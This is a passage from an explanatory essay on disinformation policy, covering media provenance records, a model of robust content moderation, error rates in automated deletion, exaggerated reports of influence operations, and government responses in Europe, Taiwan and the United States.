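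Some ordinary products now use the standard, but it is far from universal. Several manufacturers sell cameras that can sign pictures, Google's Pixel 10 phones have done so since 2025, and OpenAI attached records to Sora's videos. Most older devices can't sign pictures, and screenshots and many uploads remove the record. When *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled Sora video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, and it put that sign where few would look. A California law passed that year requires large platforms to start showing these records in January 2027. There seems to be no reliable count of how many images in circulation carry a record.

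Wider use of these records would make genuine clips without one much less credible than they are today, including those from a villager with an old phone or a witness who removed the record to stay anonymous. Suppose half the clips of an alleged massacre are genuine, and no fake carries a valid record. If 2 percent of genuine clips carry one, a clip without a record is still 49.5 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 percent do, the likelihood falls to 9 percent.

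News organizations can reduce this problem by checking such footage and signing it themselves, without naming the person who filmed it. The signature would show that the organization published the clip, which also helps against counterfeit logos. How much it helps depends on the organization's reputation. The readers in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment had a source they trusted, but people without one would gain little.

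### What a moderator can guarantee

In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) ask what a platform can achieve if it controls what people see but not how they react. In their model, a sender posts something about the state of the world, a moderator can block, label or alter it, and a reader then decides what to do. They call moderation robustly effective if no change in the reader's behaviour could restore the original outcome.

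Suppose a town's water is unsafe one day in ten, and only the person running one social media account knows which days. The account posts a warning on exactly those days, so its readers can drink safely on the other nine. If the platform deletes the warnings, readers can no longer drink on every safe day and avoid the unsafe ones, whatever rule they follow.

An account might post the same warning against drinking the water every day without knowing whether the water is safe. Readers who believe the warning never drink the water. If the platform deletes or labels the posts, some of these readers may start drinking it, but the platform can't guarantee this because they could all keep avoiding it.

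Kominers and Shapiro use a classic theorem about information to prove more generally that moderation can be robust only if it removes information about the world, so that readers can't reconstruct the original message from what remains. A fact-check removes no information, so a reader who thinks the platform applies its labels without regard to the truth can ignore them and behave as before. Under a technical condition, they show that some such sceptical belief always exists when moderation removes no information.

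Liars and censors have an advantage because deleting an accurate warning is certain to have an effect, while deleting uninformed nonsense is not. Flooding works in the same way when attention is limited. If economists find a recession, a leader who says "experts will tell you the economy is doing badly, but it is not" has repeated the finding. A leader who fills the news with something unrelated can stop people from learning about it at all. King and colleagues inferred this strategy from the Chinese government's cheerful posts. The model also implies that clearing away the flood can only give readers the chance to learn about the recession. They may still ignore the news or distrust whoever reports it.

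Robustness is a demanding test, and a defence that fails it may still help most people. Kominers and Shapiro cite survey experiments in which participants believed statements less when a fact-checker had flagged them, even if they had little trust in fact-checkers. They also compiled the past policies of 13 platforms. Rules on privacy, copyright and spam came early and lasted. Rules on misinformation came later, and X and Meta have ended or greatly reduced fact-checking by outside organizations. This pattern fits the theory, but cost and political pressure could also explain it. Kominers also works with a16z crypto, which invests in social media platforms and reviewed a draft for compliance.

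### Removal and freedom of expression

Removal is not generally attractive under the model, because the same information can have good and bad uses, and because the moderator must remove every version of it wherever readers might find it. Removal also works most reliably on informative posts, where it usually does the most harm to free expression. Kominers and Shapiro note that Chinese censors are stricter about the details of planned protests than about criticism of the government.

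Even a low error rate can make most deletions wrong when an operation's posts are rare. Suppose an operation writes 1,000 of a million posts, and software catches 90 percent of those 1,000 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would delete 900 of the operation's posts and 9,990 from other people, so 92 percent of the deletions would be wrong. For nine in ten deletions to be right, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 ordinary posts. Harris warns that heavy-handed moderation may worsen some of the damage misinformation does, and people who see harmless posts disappear have good reason to trust the platform less.

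Removing accounts for deceiving people about who runs them is easier to justify than removing posts for being false. A network of invented Ukrainian soldiers breaks a rule against such deception whatever the accounts say about the war, while a real Ukrainian who holds the same opinions can keep posting them. Because dissidents and whistleblowers often use false names, coordination and impersonation are better grounds for removal than anonymity.

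### Exaggerated reports of an operator's power

Facebook's security staff popularized the term "perception hacking" in 2020 for attempts to exploit the belief that manipulation is everywhere. On the eve of the American midterm elections in November 2018, people claiming to speak for the Internet Research Agency boasted on a website that they controlled thousands of fake accounts and could sway the result. They listed some Instagram accounts, most of which Facebook had already blocked. Such a boast can damage faith in an election without changing any votes, but only if people hear and believe it. Exaggeration can also help a contractor such as the Social Design Agency impress its clients.

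Exaggeration can do harm even when no operator wants it. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024) examines at least 37 X accounts that posted similar messages on 19 August 2024 supporting the Australian senator Linda Reynolds, who was suing a former staff member for defamation. Hardly anyone saw the original posts, but real users shared screenshots with hundreds of thousands of people and speculated that Reynolds had paid for them. Within two days the story was national news. Some reports called a foreign state the likely culprit, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that foreign state actors might be targeting her.

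Thomas found no evidence for either theory. The same accounts posted about Canadian politics and Los Angeles animal services, and argued both sides. They looked like a commercial network that used AI to comment on the news, probably to make the accounts seem real before selling them as followers. The commercial motive is also an inference, on Thomas's part, but it explains the mixture of topics much better than a plot involving Reynolds does. Readers had noticed that the accounts were fake and assumed they had a political purpose.

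Journalists and officials have good reasons not to say less about these operations. Voters can't prepare for a method they have never heard of, and people falsely accused in a fake video need a public correction. If officials hide an operation that later comes to light, their silence will look suspicious. Thomas asks for slower reporting that is clear about when there is no proof, rather than for silence.

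A public report should therefore answer three questions:

- **Reach:** How many real people saw the material, and what share is that of the intended audience?
- **Confidence:** Who is responsible, how sure are the investigators, and what evidence supports the claim?
- **Known effect:** Has anyone measured a change in what people believe or do?

In the Australian case, a good first report would have said that a few dozen accounts had posted similar messages, that hardly anyone had seen the messages before the screenshots, that nobody knew who ran the accounts, and that there was no evidence of any effect. Many editors would have decided that such a report wasn't newsworthy.

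The standard may not be enough to prevent general suspicion. Hoes and colleagues found that news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true statements about as much with a note that misinformation is rare as without one. They suggest that a specific number might work better than a vague reassurance. A follow-up experiment could compare an alarming report, a report that states reach, confidence and known effect, and no report.

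### Europe, Taiwan and the United States

European governments have combined public exposure with regulation. France set up its monitoring agency, Viginum, in 2021, and Sweden opened a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to give researchers access to data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Researchers' access to data may prove one of the more valuable measures, since outsiders often can't judge an operation's reach without it.

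The EU has also used removal, banning broadcasts by RT and Sputnik in March 2022. Its General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July as a proportionate response to the war. The outlets still reached some Europeans through copied websites. When the EU banned more Russian outlets in 2024, Russia blocked 81 European ones, which left Russians with less access to outside news.

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, two days after the authorities released intelligence summaries describing a campaign of about 25,000 TikTok accounts for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The summaries contained little proof that Russia was responsible and no evidence of how many votes the campaign had changed. The court also cited undeclared campaign spending. Reporters later found that a mainstream party had paid for a campaign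 that ended up helping Georgescu. Cancelling an election can itself convince voters that taking part is pointless, so it requires stronger evidence of a campaign's effect than publicly disclosing the campaign does.

Taiwan relies more on speed. Its ministries have aimed to answer a false rumour within an hour or so, with a short illustrated text that people can forward in chat groups, while volunteers and independent fact-checkers handle questions from the public. In February 2020 a rumour spread that mask production would cause a shortage of toilet paper. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, posted a cartoon of himself from behind with the message that everyone has only one bottom, and explained that the two products use different materials. Officials say the panic soon ended, but it might have ended anyway when shops restocked. Quick official replies also depend on people trusting the government,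 and opposition voters may not. In 2022 the regulator shelved a proposed law that would have let authorities seek warning labels on disputed posts, after strong objections over free speech.

The United States has closed much of its system for countering foreign influence operations. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused it of censoring Americans. In August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. RAND's 2016 commentary had called for stronger American broadcasting abroad, but large cuts to Voice of America began in March 2025.

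The charge of censorship had some basis. The Global Engagement Center had funded a British organization that also rated American news sites, including conservative ones, as likely to spread disinformation. A foreign affairs office should not help anyone rate domestic media, even indirectly. But the government could have banned such grants and kept the investigators. Thomas notes that credible attributions to a state usually come from platforms or from law enforcement, which can obtain private data with a warrant. The FBI affidavit on Doppelganger is an example.

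AI companies have taken over some of this work with their threat reports, but they decide for themselves what to publish and can't compel a contractor to hand over its plans.
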